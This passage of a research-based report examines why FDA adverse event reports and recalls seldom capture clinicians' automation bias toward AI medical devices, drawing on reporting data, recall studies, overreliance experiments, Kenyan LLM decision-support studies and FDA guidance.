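Missing alerts are somewhat harder to notice, because someone has to learn about the emergency in another way. Babic and colleagues describe two reports about the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rhythms and alarms remotely. In both, users found that the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither patient suffered a severe outcome, but the same failure could kill someone. The number of reports is a poor guide to how dangerous a defect is, since Dario's meter has more than a hundred times as many reports, many of them about user mistakes.

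A wrong diagnosis from an image-reading program is usually noticed only if somebody checks it later. In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health found 137 reports for the product code that covers HeartFlow's blood flow analysis. It attributes many of them to HeartFlow's regular reviews of its own results, which turn up possible false negatives. The maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning program, reported small issues with its own product more than 90 times.

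By contrast, Hardian Health found no reports or recalls for ten product codes covering 244 stand-alone AI devices, including most of the programs that detect cancer or flag urgent scans. Its count of reports is slightly low, because Babic's table lists two under one of these codes, a malfunction and an injury involving triage software, but two is still very few for that many devices.

Hardian Health argues that manufacturers and users aren't reporting errors, since even a program with 95% accuracy gets one case in 20 wrong. Such neglect probably explains part of the shortfall in reports. But a miss that the labeling allows for is arguably not a malfunction, so a thousand separate misses might not require a single report.

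Some defects go unreported even though users know about them. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage program so unhelpful that emergency department doctors ignore it. The program has failed, but nobody reports it to the FDA because nobody is hurt and nobody thinks of poor usefulness as something to report.

### Defects that show only across many patients

Many of the errors most typical of machine learning can't be recognized from one patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of a disease for someone who turns out not to have it. That is not evidence of a malfunction, because the prediction also implies a 20% chance of no disease.

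Suppose the device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having the disease, and 30 of them have it. The prediction looks good for those 30 and looks reasonable but unlucky for the other 70, so nobody reviewing a single patient would have grounds to file a report.

Together, the 100 results leave almost no doubt that the 80% figure is wrong. If it were accurate, about 80 patients would be ill, with a standard deviation of four (the square root of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2). Only 30 are ill, which is more than 12 standard deviations lower. The device is badly miscalibrated, because its probabilities don't match how often the disease occurs. It also can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, since it gives everyone the same number.

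An error this large could be found with far fewer than 100 patients. A doctor who followed up ten of them would expect eight to be ill but would typically find three. If the 80% figure were accurate, the chance of finding three or fewer would be below one in a thousand. But somebody has to keep a tally, and the ten patients may have seen ten different doctors.

Smaller errors are much harder to catch. If 70 of the 100 patients were ill, a doctor with ten patients would expect eight and typically find seven, which nobody would notice. Even with all 100 results, the difference would be only two and a half standard deviations.

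#### Drift and subgroup errors

A program can also be accurate when it goes on sale and become less accurate later, if the mix of patients or the relationship between their characteristics and the disease changes. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a company tests a triage tool in a general hospital setting, and a hospital then uses it to manage the queue for intensive care.

This happened to a prediction model that the Veterans Health Administration used nationally, according to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026). Over time, the model's false positives increased and a smaller share of its positive predictions was correct. Clinicians already expect some false positives from a prediction model, so an extra one would look like the others. Lin and colleagues likewise warn that MAUDE may not capture diagnostic errors caused by drift.

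Errors that affect one group of patients are hidden in the same way. In another of Babic's examples, a skin cancer program relies on strong contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, so it wrongly flags harmless moles more often in paler patients. A dermatologist who sees one false alarm cannot tell that skin color caused it. To find out, someone would at a minimum have to compare two patients who were alike in every medically relevant way except skin color.

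Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to test for this kind of instability and to file quarterly updates on changes to the training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use a device. These measures would suit such defects far better than individual reports do, but they would depend on manufacturers looking hard for faults in their own products.

### What do recalls add?

In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that violates the laws the FDA enforces. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves. Because a recall covers a product rather than a single patient's case, it can reveal defects that no individual report would.

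Besides Lin and colleagues, two teams classified the causes of AI device recalls: Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*.

| Study | Devices recalled | Recalls | Main causes |
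|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 182 | Diagnostic or measurement error (109), delay or loss of function (44), physical hazard (14), biochemical hazard (13) |
| Lin and colleagues | 40 of 691 (5.8%) | 113 | Software (85), physical or patient-related harm (26) |
| Chen and colleagues | Not given, among 878 | 162 | Software design (68), still under investigation (37), device design (13) |

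The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added together. Lee and colleagues also count each recall-device pair separately, so one fault can appear several times. A "diagnostic or measurement error" doesn't always come from software. One recall on Lin's list involved badly formulated chemical probes that produced false positives.

Even so, software is a much larger problem for these devices than for others. Chen and colleagues attribute 46% of AI device recalls to causes explicitly related to software, compared with 9% for all devices cleared through the same main FDA route. Excluding the 37 recalls still under investigation, the figure for AI devices is 60%.

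Many of the recalls involve the same kinds of visible failure as the reports. Lin's list includes programs that started too slowly, displayed flipped images, brought up the wrong patient's scan, or calculated the wrong dose. But one recall was for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a test correctly identifies, so nobody could measure it from a single case.

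#### Most recalled devices had no report

Comparing recalls with adverse event reports gives a rough test of how well MAUDE reveals defects. Lin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports (39%), but only 26 of the 655 without any (4%). A report is therefore a useful warning sign, but 26 of the 40 recalled devices (65%) had no reports, so anyone who relied on reports alone would have missed most of them.

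A second study has almost the same result. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) identified 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 1.2 years between authorization and recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) matched the same devices with MAUDE, and by its count 29 of the 43 (67%) had no report there.

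The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they are not fully independent. Both may also have missed reports with a misspelled name or no clearance number. A recall may have no matching report because the company fixed the fault before anyone ran into it. Some recalls had little to do with safety in use, such as one for poor documentation of quality procedures.

Recalls miss defects too, because a manufacturer can often fix a bug with a software update that it doesn't label as a recall. Lee and colleagues left out these updates. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received a new software version, and an outsider can't easily tell which of those updates corrected something dangerous.

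### Does any recall category cover use or reliance?

Lee and colleagues sorted causes into five categories: the four in the table and changes made after a product went on sale. None covers how people used the device. Lin's categories also describe the product, except those for patient harm.

The FDA's list of root causes for recalls includes "use error". Chen and colleagues found it in two of the 162 AI device recalls, or about 1%. It was no more common among all devices cleared through the same route, at 273 of 43,100 recalls, or about 0.6%. The causes come mainly from manufacturers' investigations, which the FDA then checks.

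The rarity of "use error" recalls is little evidence of how often people make mistakes, because a company can recall only its products. If users keep choosing the wrong setting, the company can change the screen or rewrite the instructions, and would then have good reason to list the cause as device design or labeling. Even the two "use error" recalls may not involve anyone who trusted an output too much.

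Ren and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, writing that "use-related deviations most often triggered recalls". They base this on a problem code for usage, which appeared in MAUDE reports or manufacturers' safety notices for 31 of the 903 devices. Companies had recalled 12 of these devices (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjusting for other characteristics, the team estimated that devices with the code had 3.3 times the hazard of recall (95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.7).

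"Triggered" is too strong for this evidence. The code shows that someone had reported a usage problem with the device at some point, but the recall may have been for a different fault. The recall may even have come before the report, since the team recorded only whether a code had ever appeared. Many of the safety notices also announce corrective actions, which makes them similar to recalls, so the two would tend to occur together.

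Twelve recalled devices had the usage code, 11 had the code for software problems and 10 had the code for output problems, so usage problems barely stand out. Ren and colleagues describe the usage code as covering failure to use a device as the manufacturer expected. That description leaves out a user who follows the instructions and believes a wrong answer from the device.

### Which defects could mislead a clinician?

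Software defects are clearly easier to identify in these records than clinician reliance. Reporters can choose from several codes for faulty software and wrong results, manufacturers can retest the product, and a later recall can confirm a reported defect. None of the recall studies has a separate category for reliance, and a recall would not confirm that it occurred.

The reports' advantage in revealing software defects is smallest for the defects most likely to lead to automation bias. Most of the events in the Macquarie University sample, like a frozen screen or an interrupted scan, are easy to report but give clinicians no wrong answer to believe. A wrong but believable output, such as a figure of 80%, is much more likely to mislead a doctor and much less likely to be reported.

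## Why would automation bias rarely appear in these reports?

Even a clear case of automation bias could fail to reach MAUDE, or could be reported in a way that nobody would recognize as automation bias. Suppose a hospital uses a program that checks chest CT scans for nodules, small spots in the lung that are sometimes early cancers. One evening, a radiologist with 30 scans left to read opens one that the program has marked "no finding". A 9-millimeter nodule is visible in the left lung. The radiologist scrolls quickly through the images, trusts the program's result and signs a normal report.

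The event meets all three conditions for automation bias. The output was wrong, the nodule was visible, and the radiologist accepted the output without weighing the image. But it could still be lost from the record at five points.

### How one event disappears

Someone has to notice the error before anyone can report it. The program and the radiologist agreed, so nothing prompts a second look. If the nodule is harmless, probably nobody will learn of the mistake. If it is a cancer, another hospital may find it 18 months later without asking for the old scan. Babic and colleagues compare unreported problems to crimes that are missing from arrest statistics because nobody caught the offender.

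Even if the second hospital looks at the old scan and sees the nodule, the staff may well regard the miss as ordinary human error, since radiologists overlooked nodules long before they had software to help. The signed radiology report carries the radiologist's name and may not mention the program. A risk manager who doesn't know what the program displayed has no reason to think a device was involved or to file an adverse event report.

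Suppose the risk manager learns that the program missed the nodule too. If the delay has put the patient's life at risk, the first hospital must report it even though nothing malfunctioned. But if surgeons removed the tumor successfully, in an operation the patient would have needed anyway, the delay arguably caused no serious injury, and the manufacturer would have to report the event only if it counted as a malfunction. A program labeled as missing some nodules arguably hasn't malfunctioned when it misses one.

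If somebody does file a report, they might write only that the software missed a nodule and that the diagnosis came 18 months late. That would be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell whether the radiologist had examined the left lung, or had seen the software's result before looking at the images. Only the radiologist could supply those details, and few would remember one scan among thousands. A radiologist who expects a lawsuit also has little reason to volunteer that they barely looked.

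Finally, a researcher has to classify the report. Under the Macquarie team's one-category rule, the researcher would probably classify it as an algorithm error, which leaves out the radiologist's part.

Nobody has measured what share of events get past each of these five points. If half got past each one, about 31 of every 1,000 events would remain for an analyst to recognize (1,000 × 0.5⁵). If one in five did, most likely none would remain.

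### What reporters leave blank

The structured fields on the form could make up for some of what the narrative omits, but reporters often leave them empty. Babic and colleagues counted a field as missing if it was blank or marked "No information", and compared their 943 reports on AI devices with reports on devices in general:

| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, devices in general |
|---|---|---|
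| Event location | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Event date | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high. The article reports 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information" for that field, and those 610 reports are 65% of the total. Both 73% and 65% are well above the 43% for devices in general.

The gap may have little to do with AI. Most of the AI reports concern just two products, so the percentages largely reflect how two companies fill in forms. Reports on devices of every kind also have missing locations.

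For the missed nodule, the reporter's occupation would be the most useful of these fields. A radiologist who filed the report has probably seen the scan, while a relative's account may be secondhand. But even a report with every field filled in would not show what the radiologist looked at. In about a third of the reports they read, Handley and colleagues could not tell whether AI was involved at all, and it is harder still to tell whether a clinician overtrusted it.

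### Which software is outside device law?

The nodule program analyzes medical images, so it is a device under US law and its manufacturer has reporting duties. Much of the other software that advises clinicians is not a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software that meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

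1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as an ECG tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, not patients, with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables those professionals to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

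The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. It also covers programs that recommend only one option. These fail the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to National Law Review, the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

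Small differences between programs can decide which rules apply:

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Finds or measures a suspected nodule in a scan | Device |
| Turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with one recommended diagnosis | No enforcement |
| Does the same, but also analyzes the scan | Device |
| Warns of known interactions between drugs | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
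| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |

In a version of the invented case that fits the second row, the radiologist describes the nodule correctly but then signs a summary, drafted by a language model, that wrongly recommends no follow-up. The patient suffers the same delay, and the radiologist again has the evidence but doesn't weigh it. However, the manufacturer would probably have no enforced duty to report the event.

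Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, pointed out that the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, would have treated such a program as a regulated device. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, he says the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases" and that one of the risks is a clinician not catching a wrong recommendation.

The exclusion of drug-interaction warnings also affects omission errors. If a clinician relies on a warning that never appears, as in the example from the 2012 study, the software might not count as a device today.

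The fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends, not on how clinicians behave. A program can qualify because it displays the guideline behind each recommendation, even if busy clinicians never open the guideline. If they then follow a wrong recommendation, nobody has to report the error to the FDA.

The FDA explains in its guidance that automation bias increases when people must act urgently and have no time to consider other information. For that reason, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion and remains a device. This keeps some of the riskiest software within the reporting system, but a clinician can be rushed even when the decision isn't urgent, like the radiologist with 30 scans to read.

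Device law only partly explains why so few reports describe misplaced trust. Lotter expects the new guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI, because software that analyzes images is still a device. The guidance also came too late to affect the Macquarie sample, which ends in 2021. Image-reading programs were subject to mandatory reporting all along, so the scarcity of such reports about them must have another cause.

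### A warning without matching reports

In April 2022, the FDA sent health care providers a letter about software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. The software moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue. It does not diagnose, and a radiologist still has to read every scan, including those it doesn't flag.

The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) states that "information from real-world use" suggested providers might not know this. The agency reminded them that an unflagged scan can still contain a blockage and that some programs can't assess every artery in the brain.

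A stroke doctor who sees no alert and assumes the arteries are clear makes an omission error if other signs suggest a blockage. Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient under tight time limits. This is consistent with the FDA's view that urgency makes automation bias worse.

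The Macquarie team found no reports about these programs, but its search ended about six months before the FDA's letter, so it could not have found any that the warning prompted. But the reports that Babic and colleagues collected run to 2023 and include only two under a code for triage software.

The FDA did not say where its information came from. If clinicians were misusing the software before April 2022, the agency probably learned of it outside these reports, perhaps directly from manufacturers or hospitals. The letter is therefore good evidence that a concern about reliance can exist without a matching report in MAUDE.

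The FDA's warning is weaker evidence of harm because it mentioned possible injuries but no actual ones. When a hospital uses the software correctly, a radiologist still reads the unflagged scan later. A wrong assumption about that scan might then delay the patient's care by half an hour, and nobody could easily tell whether the delay had made the stroke worse.

### What experiments can measure

An experimenter can decide when the software is wrong, show every participant the same evidence, and compare their answers with the correct ones, but someone analyzing MAUDE reports can do none of these things.

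In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarize, 457 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases. Systematically biased AI reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly protect them from its mistakes.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, also from 2023, is closer to the invented case. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong:

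| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists could see the image, so they had evidence against the wrong suggestions. Even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a high error rate for a product a hospital would buy, and no patient depended on the answers, so the size of the drop in accuracy may not carry over to a real clinic.

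Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below baseline. The review also reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often.

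More recent trials have tested large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared physicians who received some erroneous LLM recommendations with physicians who received error-free ones. All had AI training and could choose whether to consult the model. A 2026 review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites what may be the same trial as finding significant automation bias among physicians even when the model was wrong.

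In 2026, researchers also tested a voice-based assistant that suggested diagnoses while physicians questioned simulated patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign that physicians relied on it too much. It also cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Those physicians evidently didn't just copy the model's answers, and may have trusted it too little.

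Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather caution in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* (2025) that most evidence on how people work with AI comes from laboratories. Laboratory findings often fail to carry over to real clinics, which have interruptions, time pressure and local routines. Those conditions could make automation bias worse, but a clinician treating a real patient also has more reason to be careful than a volunteer reading a written case.

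*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomized trial in real care, found no sign that physicians copied the LLM. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from a physician's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. The two groups' notes also did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering, treatment or two other areas.

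The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test detects systematic differences across many notes, so a physician who accepted one bad suggestion in a hundred would hardly affect the result.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

The most informative evidence from routine care comes from 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private company, runs in and around Nairobi. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. In 2024 they could press a button in the electronic record to get advice from GPT-4o.

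In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these encounters. The reviewers could see the clinician's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes, so they could look for changes after the advice, which is almost never possible with a device report.

They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. The harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 67 encounters, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In the other 48, the clinician did not act on it.

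Helpful advice seems to have had less influence than harmful advice. The model's advice fully or partly removed a risk in the original notes in 118 encounters, but in 362 others the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan despite it. Clinicians therefore acted on about 25% of the advice that could have made a patient safer, compared with 58% of the harmful advice. The article reports 22% for helpful advice, apparently because it also counts 58 encounters in which the model offered no useful correction.

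The comparison probably overstates how gullible the clinicians were. When the researchers later audited the major cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Harmful content could then reach the final notes because the clinician changed nothing, while following helpful advice usually meant changing a plan, which takes more effort. One reviewer also gave ten of the 37 major ratings.

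Even with this information, Agweyu and colleagues could not establish automation bias. They acknowledge that they don't know what the clinician was thinking, and a clinician may have planned a treatment before asking the model but not yet written it down. The 67 cases show only that the final notes agreed with the harmful advice.

Follow-up reviews found no patient harm in the 67 cases where harmful advice reached the notes. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 4% of such cases led to harm, a sample of 67 would still contain no harmed patients about 6% of the time. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations over the three months. If harmful advice reached the notes as often in all of them as in the sample, there would have been about 1,670 such cases. At a 4% harm rate, about 67 patients would have been harmed.

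#### The later trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a newer version of the tool in a randomized trial in the same clinics in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). This version checked the notes automatically and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool.

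Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths during the trial to the tool.

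Some people may still have trusted the tool too much despite this result. The trial measured the net effect of good and bad advice, so benefits elsewhere could have hidden harm from overreliance. The researchers also caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm.

A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe in 918. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000, and the panel judged their decisions unjustified in 716. At most 277 of those 716 could be cases where clinicians fully followed the advice (195) or the advice was not clearly safe (82), so in at least 439, clinicians did not fully follow safe advice. Too little trust was therefore a bigger problem than too much in these encounters.

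But a red alert marks a disagreement between the software and the clinician. The invented radiologist's "no finding" is more like a green signal that should have been red, and this part of the review did not cover such signals. The clinicians who ignored correct warnings may also have accepted false reassurance.

These events would have been hard to find in any regulator's files. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit, much as the FDA excludes some decision-support software.

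### Is the bias invisible or mostly harmless?

There are two plausible explanations for the scarcity of reports. Automation bias may be common but invisible to the people who file them, or it may seldom hurt anyone seriously enough to require one. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| What researchers could check | If serious harm is common but invisible | If serious harm is rare |
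|---|---|---|
| Patients whose clinicians accepted wrong output | Some suffered serious injuries that nobody reported | Almost none suffered serious injuries |
| Old scans of patients with a late cancer diagnosis | The software's wrong "no finding" appears repeatedly | It appears only occasionally |
| Hospitals that start to investigate AI errors closely | Reports of serious injuries rise | Mostly harmless errors come to light |

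The Kenyan follow-up supports the idea that serious harm is rare, at least in primary care. But 38% of the patients in the record review had respiratory complaints, and only 14 of the 1,469 were 60 or older. Many such patients would probably recover even after a poor decision. The trial's 14-day follow-up was also far too short to reveal the effects of a missed cancer.

The argument that these reports miss problems is stronger for reliance itself. Radiologists and other clinicians follow wrong advice often enough in experiments that it would be surprising if they never did so at work. In Kenya, harmful advice reached the final notes in about one encounter in 22, and reviewers could see this only because they had the notes from before and after the advice. The FDA was worried about misuse of stroke software, but the Macquarie sample contained no sign of it.

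Both explanations are probably partly right, because the reporting rules, by design, usually require no report when a clinician trusts a wrong result and nobody is hurt. This also makes the fourfold harm figure for use problems hard to interpret. The small number of reports is therefore very weak evidence of how often clinicians trust software too much. It is slightly better evidence that such trust rarely causes obvious, immediate injury, since a hospital is more likely to investigate a sudden death than a cancer that somebody could have found 18 months earlier.

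It is not known how often automation bias causes serious harm. Simulations after the Kenyan trial suggested that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospitalizations.

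## What would a report need to record for reliance to be visible?

Most of the facts needed to recognize automation bias exist at the time of an event, in the software's log, the patient's record or the clinician's memory. They rarely reach the FDA because the form doesn't specifically ask for them. The three conditions for automation bias suggest what it could ask:

| Condition | What the report would record | Best source |
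|---|---|---|
| The output was wrong | The output exactly as displayed | A saved copy of the screen |
| | The software version and settings | The software's log |
| | The correct answer, and how it became known | A later test or an independent review |
| Contrary evidence was available | The images, results and symptoms the clinician had at the time | The patient's record |
| The user followed the output without weighing that evidence | The clinician's judgment before seeing the output | A note written at the time |
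| | The clinician's judgment afterwards, with reasons | The final note |
| | The time available to check | The log and the work schedule |

A report would need to record exactly what the program displayed, because the clinician can rely only on what is on the screen, and a program may calculate a 40% chance of cancer but show only "no finding". It would also need to record how the correct answer became known. A tumor on a new scan may not have been there a year earlier, so a second reading of the old scan is much better evidence that the program was wrong.

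Even a short narrative can record some of this. In a teaching example from IMDRF's coding guide, a patient's continuous glucose monitor displays 9.0 mmol/L while a separate meter displays 21.0 twice, and a health professional confirms that the monitor is wrong. These facts meet the first two conditions. The check against a separate meter also suggests that the patient weighed the evidence.

### A thin report, rewritten

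The HeartFlow false negative of January 2019 shows how much a few more details could add to a report. The account by Babic and colleagues covers the outcome and the company's explanation, but not the reasoning of the doctor who received the result. Everything in the right-hand column of the table below is invented, and there is no reason to think the real doctor did any of it.

| Field | Published account | Invented details |
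|---|---|---|
| Output as displayed | Negative | Flow reserve of 0.86, above the usual cutoff of 0.80 |
| Software version | Not given | Version 2.4, with the artery's outline edited by hand |
| Correct answer | Positive, recognized after a later CT scan | A corrected analysis of the original scan gave 0.71 |
| Other evidence | Not given | A stress test a week earlier showed poor blood flow in the same area |
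| Judgment before | Not given | "Stress test abnormal, probably needs catheterization" |
| Judgment after | Not given | "Analysis negative, catheterization cancelled"; the doctor later said they had not thought about the stress test again |
| Time to check | Not given | Two days, with no emergency |

With these details, the event meets all three conditions. But suppose the doctor had written that the patient moved during the stress test, that a colleague agreed the test was unreliable, and that they would therefore follow the analysis. The doctor would still have been wrong, but the error would not be automation bias.

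Both versions could currently get the same codes as the original, such as "False Negative Result" for the device. The Macquarie team's one-category rule would again leave out the doctor's decision.

The fuller report would support three separate entries: a false negative result, an analyst's editing mistake, and a doctor's treatment decision that followed the wrong result despite an abnormal stress test. If the doctor had given reasons for discounting the stress test, the last entry would be reasoned reliance.

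### Would a new problem code help?

The FDA no longer adds codes at manufacturers' request, so anyone who wants a code for reliance has to ask IMDRF, which typically updates its terms at least once a year. In 2025 it added 36 terms, changed 56 and retired eight, according to Boldrick and Pugh (2025). For the 2026 update, IMDRF received 380 change requests and accepted 128, and it is also reviewing the document that sets out the terms. The totals don't show whether any of the changes concern reliance.

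IMDRF's guide does include codes for faulty AI. In another teaching example, a program that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays misses a case in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease. The patient needs intensive care after a delayed diagnosis. The investigation finds that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses, and that the problem occurred only in version 2.3. The suggested codes include "False Negative Result", two for problems with AI training or validation, and five for the effects on the patient's health.

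The example does not describe what the radiologist did. The program flags suspicious X-rays for priority review, so this one may have waited unread. A radiologist may also have read it promptly and missed the pneumonia without considering the program, or may have taken the missing flag as a sign that the lungs were clear. Only the last case would be an omission error, but the codes would be the same in all three.

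Reporters can choose several codes from each family, so a code for reliance would not have to replace the one for a false negative. Deciding which family it should join is harder. If it were a root cause, only manufacturers would use it, because hospitals don't code root causes, and some manufacturers would use it to blame the doctor. If it were a device problem, hospitals could use it too, but those codes are supposed to describe observed facts, and reporters would have to infer that a clinician trusted the device too much.

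A neutral term such as "user acted on incorrect output" would avoid most of this difficulty. Reporters could record reliance without judging it, and researchers could search for the term and read the narratives to decide which cases were automation bias.

### Proposals to change reporting

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report every quarter if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions in which people use the device have changed substantially. They also support labels, modeled on nutrition labels, that would explain how to use a device and describe the patients on whom the manufacturer trained and tested it. They expect these labels to help separate analysts' errors from device errors and to reduce analysts' errors "massively".

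The quarterly reports would help show why an output was wrong, but they contain nothing about a clinician's decision. A label could give the clinician a reason for caution. For example, a doctor treating young Black women in California might hesitate to trust a program tested on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York. This is a reason for general caution, but it doesn't show that a particular result is wrong.

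"Massively" also seems too optimistic, since labeling did not stop one home ECG user from delaying care during a heart attack.

Handley and colleagues want monitoring that goes beyond the events people choose to report, and a way to trace what the algorithm contributed. Tracing would provide the output and the software version without depending on anyone's memory. It would not show what the clinician thought of the output unless the system also recorded the clinician's own judgment.

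Hospitals have also asked for changes. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) responded to an FDA request for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The request's topics included human-AI interaction, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

The association wants adverse event reporting to cover AI-specific risks. MedTech Dive quotes its concerns about bias, drift and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and 24x7 also lists algorithmic instability. These are faults in the software, so a form that listed them would still have no place to record the clinician's response.

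### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as programs built on large language models. The paper is not guidance, proposes no policy changes, and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas it discusses. Comments closed on 19 October.

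The law firm WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring that the FDA is considering for devices already on the market:

- Manufacturers would repeat benchmark tests on a schedule, and after events such as a change to the underlying model.
- Independent clinicians would review samples of real inputs and outputs.
- Regular analyses would look for declining performance as patients, data or models change.

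In return, the agency might accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale. Lenz writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asked how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

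Reliance is central to how the paper assesses risk. One of its two scales measures how independently a device acts, and the other measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper acknowledges that some users may not recognize wrong outputs and may rely on them to their detriment. The FDA is considering whether the risk is greater when the user is a patient, or a generalist rather than a specialist.

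Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists automation bias under "communication and comprehension", one of ten areas proposed for benchmark tests before sale. Such tests could show whether a program words its answers in a way that invites too much trust, but not whether a tired doctor on a night shift believes them. The paper also suggests that, for some devices, it may be right to evaluate the human and the AI as a team, which would come much closer to measuring reliance.

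By contrast, the monitoring after sale focuses on the device. Clinicians who review only inputs and outputs can find a wrong recommendation but can't tell whether anyone followed it. If each sample also included the treating clinician's notes from before and after the advice, the reviewers could make the kind of comparison that was possible in the Kenyan clinics. The FDA is considering such reviews only for devices that use generative AI, but adding the notes to them would be a small change.

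### ECRI's project with the FDA

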